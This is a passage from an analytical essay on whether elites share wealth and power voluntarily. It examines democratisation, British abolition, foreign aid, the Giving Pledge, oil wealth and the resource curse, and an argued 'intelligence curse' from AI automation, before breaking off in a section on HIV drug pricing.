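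Taiwan is the clearest example. The Kuomintang, which had ruled the island since the 1940s, ended martial law in 1987 and then allowed competitive elections. It won the first direct presidential election in 1996, lost the presidency in 2000 and regained it in 2008. But an Inside Story review of Slater and Wong's later book notes that the party faced growing demands for reform and a stronger opposition. The other two cases are harder to describe as concessions from strength. South Korea's rulers accepted direct presidential elections in 1987 after weeks of mass protest, and Indonesia's reforms followed an economic collapse and the fall of President Suharto in 1998.

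Sharing land early probably helped Taiwan and South Korea put off democracy by weakening the demand for political power. Acemoglu and Robinson note that both governments redistributed farmland around 1950, when they feared communism. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Both countries then had fairly low inequality and remained undemocratic for more than three decades.

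A ruling party that makes concessions while it is strong also shares less than it seems to. It accepts some risk of losing office because it thinks the risk is small. The Kuomintang case suggests that such a party may later accept defeat, perhaps because overturning an election would by then harm it more than waiting for the next one.

### Wealth after war and in peacetime

Researchers have a similar disagreement about wealth. In *The Great Leveler*, Scheidel argues that over thousands of years, only four kinds of violent event have greatly reduced economic inequality: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions that transform society, the collapse of states, and catastrophic plagues. Plagues raised wages by making workers scarce, while wars and revolutions destroyed fortunes or led governments to tax or seize them. In Stanford University's *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation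 between violence and inequality*, Scheidel says it is "almost universally true" that redistributing wealth has required violence.

The economic historian Daniel Waldenström thinks this is too gloomy about the past century. Waldenström (2024), in *Wealth and History*, finds that most wealth in Western countries was once held in elite fortunes and is now mainly ordinary people's property. According to the Independent Institute's review of his later book, housing and funded pensions made up about 25 per cent of wealth in 1890, and farms and businesses made up most of the rest. By 2010 housing made up about half of all wealth and pensions more than 20 per cent. Inequality fell mainly because poorer and middle-class households bought homes and saved for retirement, and less because the rich lost what they had. Waldenström (2021), in *Wealth and history*, adds that wealth concentration has stayed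 fairly low in recent decades even though total wealth has grown quickly.

Part of the disagreement comes from the periods they study. Scheidel covers all of recorded history, and for most of it few people could get a mortgage or a pension. Waldenström covers a much shorter period in rich countries, where the largest fall in wealth inequality came in the decades that included both world wars, when taxes on the rich also rose steeply. Waldenström's evidence shows that wealth can spread widely in peacetime and stay spread, but it does not prove that this would have happened without the wars.

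The peacetime spread of wealth also depended on wages and the vote, which the owners of land and factories had not granted out of kindness. Most families bought their homes and built up their pensions out of wages, which employers paid because they needed the work. Many could also vote by then, and could elect governments that supported schools and home ownership. This property made them richer and more secure, but it gave them little control over the economy. Owning a home gives no say in how a bank or a factory is run, and pension fund managers usually cast the votes that come with the fund's shares.

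## The campaign against the slave trade, foreign aid and the Giving Pledge

British elites could expect something in return for extending the vote, even if it was only protection from a revolution. Poor or enslaved people in distant countries can offer much less, so help for them is a better test of whether the powerful share when nobody forces them to. It also helps test the claim that even slight goodwill is enough to make them share once giving costs almost nothing.

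### Sixty years against the slave trade

In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves and Britain's West Indian colonies from importing them. Britain had a lot to lose. British ships had carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies that relied on slave labour produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar.

Parliament freed the slaves in those colonies in the 1830s. Britain then spent decades persuading, bribing and sometimes forcing other countries to give up the slave trade. It kept about thirty warships off West Africa in the late 1840s, and in 1850 it fought a short, undeclared war against Brazil. The campaign succeeded only in 1867, when Cuba banned further imports of slaves.

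Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost about 5,000 British lives, many of them sailors who died of disease, and 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They built the estimate from these items:

| Source of the loss | Yearly average, as a share of national income |
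|---|---|
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trading, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business from shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |

The items add up to 1.95 per cent, slightly more than the stated total. More importantly, the government spent only 0.14 per cent of national income on the patrols, diplomacy and compensation. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, and the largest item was the slave trade itself. Giving up the profits of a terrible wrong is a sacrifice, but not quite generosity. Merchants could also use some of their ships and money for other business, so the true loss may have been smaller.

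### Religion and close elections

Most Britons had thought slavery immoral since the mid-eighteenth century, but few acted against it before the 1780s. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the change mainly to the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. Many Dissenters believed that God would punish the whole nation for tolerating slavery. They also saw slave owners as allies of the aristocracy and the established Church, which kept Dissenters out of universities and many public offices. They wanted to reform England as well as to free Africans, and they had little respect for African cultures.

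The Dissenters were never a majority, but politicians needed their support. In 1807 conservatives found it easier to concede abolition than to reform Parliament. After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. The two main parties were 4 to 16 percentage points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so neither could safely offend them. In 1841 a Whig government proposed lower duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. The government fell after 33 of its members deserted it.

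British governments therefore acted under pressure, but most of it came from their own voters. Enslaved people also had some influence. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned churches, and the news turned many people in Britain against slavery.

Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a newer study by Gwee and Tan of the parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols. They found that ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols, which brought Britain no direct economic benefit.

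Kaufmann and Pape doubt that concern for foreigners alone ever makes a country accept costs this high. They think a country does so only when the cause is part of a movement to reform the country itself, and when politicians who don't believe in the cause need the support of people who do. They know of no other clear example on this scale.

### Compensation, apprenticeship and profit

The 1833 law that ended slavery in the colonies gave the owners £20 million in compensation and the enslaved nothing. Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could own a person. But wealthy property owners still dominated Parliament, and they did not want to set a precedent for taking property without payment.

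The law also required the freed people to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for five to seven years. The owners treated them no better than before. Abolitionists organised another national campaign, arguing that the country had paid to end slavery but slavery had not ended, and Parliament ended apprenticeship in 1838.

The public did not accept the costs indefinitely. From 1835 to 1846, duties that favoured sugar from the British colonies over foreign sugar cost consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then gave in to popular pressure and made the duties equal. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba grew quickly, and slave traders were soon shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the trade's peak in the 1780s.

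The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery in the British sugar islands was already in decline, and that ending it suited British capitalism. If he was right, Britain gave up much less than it seemed to. Kaufmann and Pape consider this theory discredited. Britain's shares of the slave trade and of sugar production were both rising just before abolition. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Some historians still defend parts of Williams's argument, but the decline came after abolition, which is a serious problem for it.

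Britain might also have wanted to deprive its competitors of slaves once it had none itself. That would explain its pressure on Brazil and Cuba without appealing to morality. However, West Indian planters would have gained the most, and they had little political influence by the late 1830s. Most other Britons would have paid more for sugar.

### Foreign aid since 1960

Foreign aid is a much cheaper form of help. Kaufmann and Pape calculate that rich countries gave an average of 0.33 per cent of national income from 1975 to 1996, less than a fifth of the share they estimate the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain. But if one counts only direct government spending, rich countries gave more than twice as large a share as Britain did.

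The best-known standard for aid is 0.7 per cent of national income. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics, traces this figure to an international commission in 1969. The UN General Assembly adopted it the next year and asked rich countries to make their "best efforts" to reach it by the mid-1970s. The United States declined to accept any specific target.

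Development Initiatives, a research organisation, found that only six countries had ever met the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and that the average had never exceeded 0.4 per cent since the UN adopted the target. Britain wrote the target into law in the *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015*, but ten years later it was giving less than the Act required.

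Rich countries have become much richer since 1960 without giving a larger share of their income in aid. Figures from the data-chart site Voronoi show that aid fell from 0.49 per cent of national income in 1960 to 0.21 per cent in 2000, before recovering to 0.37 per cent. Adjusted for inflation, aid rose from $39 billion to $213 billion a year. These figures imply that the donors' combined income grew about sevenfold, partly because their populations grew. If they had kept giving the 1960 share, aid would have reached about $280 billion a year.

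The recovery has since reversed. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), aid fell by 23.1 per cent after inflation in 2025, the largest yearly fall on record. It came to $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of the donors' income. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent and accounted for three-quarters of the fall, but 26 of the 34 donors gave less than the year before. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark gave more than 0.7 per cent of their income.

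The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (June 2026) forecasts that aid will fall by another 6.9 per cent in 2026. On a slightly different measure, aid would drop to 0.23 per cent of donors' income that year and 0.21 per cent by 2028. Health aid could be 29 to 46 per cent lower in 2026 than in 2024. The OECD concludes that the cuts "reflect policy choices", because aid would have grown if donors had kept giving the same share of their income. It lists tighter budgets and pressure to spend more on defence among the reasons.

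These countries still seem able to afford the aid. Their economies grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025, and about three months of growth at that rate would cover an increase in aid from 0.26 to 0.7 per cent of income.

Official aid also includes much that is not a gift to the world's poor. About 13 per cent of the 2025 total went to supporting refugees inside the donor countries. The donors and EU institutions gave $44.9 billion in direct aid to Ukraine and $29.2 billion to all of sub-Saharan Africa. Helping Ukraine may be generous, but many donors also see it as part of their own defence. The motives for the Marshall Plan were similarly mixed.

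### What the richest people have given

In 2010 Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates founded the Giving Pledge to encourage other billionaires to give away most of their money. The Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as a promise to give most of one's wealth to charitable causes, during one's life or in one's will. Signatories choose their own causes and pace. More than 250 philanthropists from 30 countries have signed. The promise is public but has no legal force, and the organisers do not track who has kept it.

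*The Giving Pledge at 15* is by Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Policy Studies, an American research centre that is critical of large fortunes. It focuses on the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the pledge in 2010. Of these, 32 were still billionaires in 2025, with a combined wealth of $908 billion. That was 283 per cent more than when they signed, or 166 per cent more after inflation.

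Collins and colleagues measured progress by dividing each signatory's gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signatory's remaining wealth. By this measure, the 32 had given away an average of 17.8 per cent. Only one living couple from 2010, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half. They had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left.

Most of the others had gained wealth faster than they gave it away. The combined fortune of the 32 grew by about 9 per cent a year even after their gifts, so they would have had to give away roughly another 9 per cent each year to stop it growing.

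The amounts are still very large. Collins and colleagues estimate that the 2010 signatories have given $206 billion. That is nearly as much as the 32 families who are still billionaires owned when they signed, about $237 billion, although the total includes gifts by other signatories and some gifts made before 2010. More than half came from Buffett and the Gateses. In 2025 Gates promised to give his foundation 99 per cent of his Microsoft stock within 20 years.

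Living signatories can still keep their promise by leaving the money in their wills, so those who have died provide a better test. Collins and colleagues found that 8 of the 22 American signatories who had died gave away at least half of their wealth, and that the average was 43 per cent. One of them, the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, gave away his whole $8 billion fortune while he was alive. These figures may rise a little, since courts and executors had not settled every estate.

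About 80 per cent of the $206 billion went to private foundations, which the donors or their families usually control. The donors can no longer spend this money on themselves, but they still decide who benefits from it and when. In 2023, however, the typical foundation of a living 2010 signatory paid out 9.2 per cent of its assets, well above the 5 per cent that American law requires.

*Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025) quotes a statement from the Giving Pledge objecting that the review used "incomplete data" and left out gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. The objection about foundations seems mistaken, since foundations received most of the money that Collins and colleagues counted. The complaint about incomplete data is fair, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. Some donors prefer to give privately, and others give through companies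 or funds that don't have to name their donors.

Signing the pledge is also a poor guide to how much someone gives. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76 per cent of his wealth, compared with 30 per cent for Buffett. Buffett has given more in dollars, over $60 billion against Soros's $32 billion.

Some billionaires have turned against the pledge. Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge* reports that Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, quietly withdrew in 2024. Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle amended his promise so he could support for-profit projects. Shibu's (2026) *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* reports that the investor Peter Thiel has urged about a dozen signatories to leave. Buffett still calls the pledge "quite a success".

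### Whether slight goodwill is enough

Bostrom and colleagues argued that a very rich leader would need only a little goodwill to give everyone a good life. Rich countries could already do a great deal of good at little cost and mostly choose not to, which seems to count against this argument. But the argument is about a much richer giver, and the same slight goodwill could have very different effects at that level of wealth.

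Suppose a donor with $60,000 a year cares about a stranger one-hundredth as much as about herself, and both value income logarithmically. She will give until the stranger has one-hundredth of her own income, or about $600, and will give nothing if the stranger already has more than that. If her income rises to $6 million and she cares about the stranger no more than before, she will give until the stranger has almost $60,000. People who give little today could therefore give generously if they became much richer.

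The share of income that donor countries give as aid has not risen since 1960. One possible reason is that many poor countries grew too, so the gap between donors and recipients may not have widened enough to lead donors to give a larger share. Some governments may also give less in the hope that others will pay, which a single dominant leader could not do.

The cuts of 2025 are harder to explain in this way. Aid fell by almost a quarter in one year, although the donors had become slightly richer and poor countries needed at least as much help as before. Governments had changed their priorities, and the people who lost the aid had no vote in the decision. Goodwill may therefore support enough aid one year and not the next, even when the aid costs donors little.

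Billionaires are a more direct test, because they could give away half of their money with little effect on how they live. American tax law also lowers the cost of giving. If the living 2010 signatories gave the further $367 billion needed to fulfil their pledges, Collins and colleagues estimate that the government could lose up to $272 billion in taxes. The donors and their heirs might bear only about a quarter of the cost. Even so, most of these signatories have kept more than half of their wealth. One likely reason is that a founder's shares also bring control of a company, and abundance does not make that control easier to give up.

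A constant share of a vast fortune could still be worth a lot. The table shows what smaller shares would be worth in the economy that Bostrom and colleagues imagined, where 5 per cent of output would pay everyone $40,000 a year.

| Share of output | Where the share comes from | Yearly payment to each person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | Rich countries' aid in 2025 | About $2,100 |
| 0.49% | Rich countries' aid in 1960 | About $3,900 |
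| 0.7% | The UN target | $5,600 |
| 1.78% | Kaufmann and Pape's estimate for Britain | About $14,200 |

The lowest payment is nearly twice the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, so a leader no more generous than today's donors could end most extreme poverty. But that payment is only about a twentieth of the income that Bostrom and colleagues had in mind. The Giving Pledge's 2010 signatories have given away 17.8 per cent of their fortunes, and a leader who gave away the same share of the economy's productive assets could fund payments of more than $140,000 a year. This comparison is probably too hopeful, because the signatories volunteered and make up only about 13 per cent of American billionaires.

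Countries with similarly high incomes also differ greatly in how much they give. In 2025 Norway gave 1.03 per cent of its income and the United States roughly 0.1 per cent. In the imagined economy, Norway's share would pay everyone about $8,200 a year and the American share about $800. Above a certain level of wealth, how much the leader gives may depend more on which country or company it is, and which voters or shareholders it has to satisfy, than on how much richer it becomes.

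## Oil wealth in Norway, Alaska and the petrostates

Norway, one of the most generous aid donors, owes much of its wealth to oil. Oil money is a windfall, an extremely large gain from holding a resource rather than from ordinary competition. Pumping oil takes few workers, so a government with enough oil can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing the rest of the population. Oil states therefore give some idea of how leaders behave when their income does not depend on their people.

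### Norway's fund

Drillers found the first large Norwegian oilfield in 1969. The state takes most of the profit through a 78 per cent tax on oil companies, its own stakes in the fields and its shares in the oil company Equinor. This money goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests it abroad. Each year the government withdraws enough to cover the gap between its spending and its other income. Under a guideline from 2001, withdrawals over time should not exceed the fund's expected return after inflation. The limit was 4 per cent of the fund's value until 2017 and has been 3 per cent since.

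Norway's oil fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner on 30 June 2026, according to *The investments* (2026) by NBIM, the arm of the central bank that manages it. That is about 4 million kroner for each Norwegian, or roughly $400,000 at ten kroner to the dollar. The state paid in 94 billion kroner in the first half of the year, 0.4 per cent of the total, so the fund's growth now depends mainly on its investments. They have returned an average of 4.3 per cent a year since 1998, after inflation and costs, according to NBIM's *Annual report 2025*.

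Norwegians benefit from the oil fund through hospitals, schools, pensions and lower taxes rather than a cheque. A withdrawal of 3 per cent would come to about 120,000 kroner per person a year. NBIM's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) names the Norwegian people as the fund's owners, represented by the government and parliament. The finance ministry sets the investment strategy and the central bank carries it out, so citizens control the fund only through their votes.

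Norway's parliament agreed in 1971 that the state should manage the oil for the whole country, but governments then spent freely, and a collapse in the oil price in 1986 led to a recession. Parliament created the fund in 1990, but the first deposit came only in 1996, once the budget was in surplus. The right-wing Progress Party campaigned for years to spend more of the money, but when its leader, Siv Jensen, became finance minister in 2013, she kept to the spending guideline. She was in office when the limit fell to 3 per cent.

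### Alaska's cheques

Alaska sold drilling rights for $900 million in 1969, a year after the discovery of its largest oilfield, and spent the money within a few years. Many residents thought the politicians had wasted it. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. Politicians may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund began with $734,000 and has reached $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 per resident.

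Governor Jay Hammond wanted the fund to pay every resident a yearly dividend, partly to give each of them a personal reason to defend it. His first version paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. The state then paid everyone $1,000, children included. For more than three decades afterwards, a formula gave residents about half of the fund's average earnings.

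In 1999 about 83 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the earnings on government. But Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980, and the state ran short of money when oil prices fell in the 2010s. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the dividend, which cut it to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that the governor and legislature could set the dividend annually, like any other spending, and did not have to follow the formula. In 2018 a new law allowed the state to withdraw about 5 per cent of the fund's value each year but did not settle how much should go to residents.

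Politicians have fought over the division ever since. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022, after oil prices jumped. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that the legislature approved $1,000 each, plus $200 of energy relief, for nearly 600,000 people in 2026. The 1982 payment would be worth more than $3,000 today.

Alaska withdrew $4.0 billion from the Permanent Fund for its budget and the dividend, according to Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026). The basic dividend now takes about 15 per cent of that, and most of the rest pays for public services. The fund supplies about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, so a larger dividend would mean fewer services or new taxes. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, argues that cutting the dividend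 to fund government hurts poorer and middle-income families. The cut by itself does hurt them, since a family of four that loses $4,000 gives up 10 per cent of a $40,000 income but only 1 per cent of a $400,000 income. Whether poorer and middle-income families lose overall depends on how much they use the services the money funds.

Alaskans have preserved the Permanent Fund's principal much better than its dividend, because only the principal has constitutional protection. Inflation can still reduce the principal's real value. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that, two years in a row, the state moved none of the fund's earnings into the principal to offset inflation.

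### Two oil-rich dictatorships

Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. From 1995 to 2014, each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
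| Early childhood deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| The same, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average for comparison | 32 | 89 |

In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle controlled the oil money. American prosecutors accused his son, a government minister with an official salary of less than $100,000, of amassing more than $300 million in assets. In a 2014 settlement, the son gave up a Malibu mansion and a Ferrari.

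Oman's Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south. Eibl and Hertog argue that threats like this lead oil-rich autocrats to spend on welfare. Qaboos built hospitals and schools but allowed no political parties, so Omanis received a large share of the benefits and very little power.

Drago and Laine also mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion and where about 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is a weaker example because minerals still in the ground generate no income and the country has suffered decades of war.

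### Whom a ruler has to pay

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues developed selectorate theory to explain why some rulers serve the public and others enrich a few friends. They assume that every ruler wants above all to stay in office. The "selectorate" is everyone who has a say in choosing the ruler or could become one of the ruler's supporters. The "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs, such as a group of generals or about half of the voters.

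Suppose a country has a selectorate of 1 million adults and its ruler has $100 million to spend. He can give cash to his coalition or fund healthcare worth $300 to every adult.

| | Ruler needs 1,000 supporters | Ruler needs 500,000 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for each supporter | $100,000 | $200 |
| Value of healthcare to each supporter | $300 | $300 |
| Chance that a random adult is in the coalition | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |

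A ruler who needs the support of 1,000 people will pay them privately. Once he needs more than about 333,000 supporters, healthcare becomes the better way to please them, and everybody else benefits too.

The last row affects how much the ruler must spend. A rival can offer the ruler's supporters a large sum to change sides, but they cannot be sure that the rival will keep them once he is in power. If he might choose any 1,000 adults, a defector risks losing $100,000 a year for a tiny chance of getting it back. The ruler can therefore pay his supporters much less than he has and keep the rest. Critics reply that generals and party bosses often have their own sources of power, so they may be harder to replace than this suggests.

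Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, add the risk of revolution. A threatened ruler can spend more on the public, or he can restrict what they call coordination goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, which help people organise. These restrictions also harm business. A ruler who takes 30 per cent of a $10 billion economy in tax collects $3 billion a year. If the restrictions shrink the economy by a fifth, he loses $600 million of that, while a ruler who gets his $3 billion from oil loses almost nothing.

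Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore expect oil-rich rulers with small coalitions to prefer repression, and they find that such rulers are the most likely to stay in power. Norwegian governments already needed the support of a large part of the population when the oil arrived, and oil did not change that.

### The evidence for a resource curse

The resource curse is the claim that rulers who depend on oil or minerals for revenue govern worse and share less. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships last, increases some kinds of corruption and makes civil war more likely in poor and middle-income countries. Other minerals are linked to civil war but not consistently to dictatorship.

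Oil seems to have begun protecting dictators only around 1980. From 1960 to 1979, dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. Afterwards, those without oil were almost three times more likely to do so. Ross attributes the change to the 1970s, when many developing countries nationalised their oil industries, which gave rulers money that had previously gone to foreign companies. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy between 1960 and his review.

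One common explanation is that people who pay little tax demand less from their government. An experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers gives this some support. A "taxation" treatment led villagers to monitor officials more closely, but a "windfall" treatment did not.

Some studies find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it harms only poor or weakly governed ones. Windfalls can still make elected politicians behave worse. In Brazil, a 10 per cent rise in federal transfers to town governments went with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found.

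The economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik argued in 2006 that the effect of resources on national income depends on a country's institutions. Where courts and officials are honest, ambitious people do best by starting businesses, and resource wealth raises income. Where they are corrupt, the same people may do better by grabbing a share of the oil money, and income tends to fall. This fits the contrast between Norway and Equatorial Guinea, but Ross points out that if windfalls also damage institutions, a country hoping to copy Norway may lose the protection those institutions provide just as the money arrives.

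*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011), by contrast, found no sign that growing dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. Earlier studies mostly compared countries with one another, whereas Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800.

Whether oil appears to protect dictators depends heavily on the method of comparison. Suppose one country has had oil and a dictator since 1950, while another has no oil and became a democracy in 1985. Comparing the two suggests that oil protects dictators, but differences in their religion, history or neighbours might also explain the result. Comparing the first country only with its own past removes that problem. But because its government never changed, its past can't show whether it would have become a democracy without oil.

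*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2012) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data. Ross recounts that allowing the effect of oil to differ after 1980 overturned the original result. Another team found that part of the original analysis had left out 51 dictatorships, including every oil-rich one that had never become a democracy. Later studies suggest that both sides were partly right, because short-term rises in oil income have no consistent effect, while high oil income over many years helps dictators survive.

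Haber and Menaldo reasonably warn about confusing cause and effect, but this confusion is more likely to make studies understate oil's effect than overstate it. Oil companies avoid badly governed countries, so if oil did not help dictatorships survive, they should produce less of it than democracies. There is therefore a strong case that oil has prolonged dictatorships since about 1980, but only a weak one that it turns healthy democracies into dictatorships.

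### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine think that AI could have the same effect as oil on a much larger scale. Their "intelligence curse" would develop as follows:

1. Companies use AI to do the work of junior office staff, at first simply by hiring fewer of them. Better systems later replace managers, and robots take over physical work.
2. Companies earn their money from AI, and governments tax those companies instead of wages.
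3. Educating people and keeping them healthy no longer raises tax revenue, so governments have less reason to pay for it.
4. People without wages can no longer strike, move to a better employer or influence companies through what they buy.

Drago and Laine give the example of schoolteachers. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but teachers will still lose their jobs if the state has no reason to fund schools and parents cannot afford fees. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

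Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil can run out, which gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, but AI will keep improving. Oil-rich rulers also need people as soldiers and officials. With AI surveillance and armed drones, a ruler might not need to buy off a rebellion as Qaboos did.

They propose three remedies. The first is to develop defences against AI disasters, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases and using AI to make software more secure, so that governments have less reason to put all AI under central control. The second is to spread AI widely through cheap open-weight models, tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and eventually personal AI systems that earn money for their users. The third is to strengthen democracy with faster courts, campaign finance reform and perhaps a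 sovereign wealth fund, which some Americans now propose for AI.

The second part is the most distinctive but the least secure. Drago and Laine accept that tools for workers will only delay full automation. After that, people would depend on owning AI, and their ownership would depend on laws they might no longer have the power to defend.

### How far the comparison holds

Norway is an obvious problem for the argument. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were also already democracies when they found large amounts of oil or gas. They remained democracies and spent much of the revenue through ordinary public budgets, though they saved far less than Norway. Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that freedom in the world had declined for 19 years in a row by 2024. That is a good reason to worry about many countries, but it implies that the curse would depend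 on weak institutions as well as on AI.

A better reply is that Norwegians have kept working. By Drago and Laine's own figures, about 70 per cent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so Norway still has good reason to educate its people.

In Kuwait, oil provides most of the government's revenue, and most citizens with jobs work for the state, which gives them secure salaries and free healthcare. In 2024 the emir suspended the elected parliament, but the salaries continued. Rulers may therefore keep paying citizens whose work they hardly need, but be much less willing to share power with them. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of Kuwait's residents and do much of the work, but receive few of these state benefits.

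AI might also produce a smaller windfall than oil. Oil is scarce, so it often sells for far more than it costs to pump. If many companies offered similar AI systems, competition could push prices down towards the cost of running them, and customers would receive most of the gain. Drago and Laine want to encourage this, but Nayebi's model implies that it would leave less profit to tax. A company can also move its computers abroad, which it can't do with an oilfield.

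The most important objection is that people keep their votes when they lose their jobs. In selectorate theory, a democratic government needs a large coalition because of how elections work, regardless of who pays the taxes. A majority without wages would have an even stronger reason to elect politicians who promised to tax AI companies and share the money. After the Reform Acts extended the vote to more people in Britain, it proved hard to take back.

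But election results matter only if soldiers, police and officials carry them out. At present, a leader who wanted to ignore an election would need many of them to cooperate, and some would probably refuse. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed only the leader, his winning coalition could shrink to the few people who controlled those systems, even though everyone could still vote.

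## HIV drugs and COVID-19 vaccines

The Chamberlens kept their forceps secret and Volvo gave its seat belt away, but both inventions were cheap to copy. A country that gives away a barrel of oil has one barrel fewer, whereas Volvo could still fit as many seat belts as before and lost only its exclusive use of the design. The belt halved the rate of injury in accidents, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that it has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

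Drugs and vaccines are also cheap to copy, but they cost far more to invent. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research and trials and then make each pill for a few cents. Patents let it charge much more than the pill costs to make for about 20 years, and without a reward like this fewer companies would do the research. But most people with HIV in poor countries could not have paid the patent holders' prices, so keeping the drugs from them earned the companies almost nothing.

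### The price of HIV treatment

In 1996, researchers at a conference in Vancouver reported that combinations of antiretroviral drugs could turn HIV from a fatal illness into a manageable one. Four years later, only one in a thousand Africans with HIV was receiving treatment, according to *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011). The companies that held the patents charged $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year.

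Indian companies could copy the drugs legally because India granted no patents on medicines themselves until 2005. In early 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year. The same drugs cost about $10,400 in the United States, according to MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day*. Indian companies also put three drugs into a single pill, which was harder in rich countries because three companies held the patents.

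| Year | Yearly price in poor countries | Main reason for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $10,000 to $15,000 | |
| 2001 | About $1,000 | Activists pressed patent holders for discounts |
| 2003 | About $350 | Generic makers competed for a new market |
| 2005 | About $140 | Large buyers negotiated with generic makers |
| 2018 | Under $100 for most common combinations | Further competition |

The explanations up to 2005 largely follow *A Dollar A Day*, a history of the price fall, and the last price comes from UNAIDS's *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021). *A Dollar A Day* credits activists with the first and largest cut, but considers the generic market more important because it made low prices last. Once several companies were competing, none could raise the price alone, as a company can by withdrawing a discount.

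The patent holders resisted. In 1998, 41 drug companies sued Nelson Mandela's government over a law meant to make cheap medicines easier to obtain in South Africa. They dropped the case in April 2001 after an international outcry. That November, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) declared that its patent rules should not prevent countries from protecting public health.

Africa accounted for only about 1 per cent of the world's drug sales, so the companies were probably more worried about prices elsewhere. Suppose a company has 500,000 patients in rich countries who pay $10,000 each, and could also sell to 5 million poor patients at a profit of $50 each. The new sales would earn it $250 million. But if rich countries learned of the low price and used it to negotiate a 5 per cent discount, the company would lose the same amount. A company can therefore lose money by sharing a technology,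 even when copies cost almost nothing to make.

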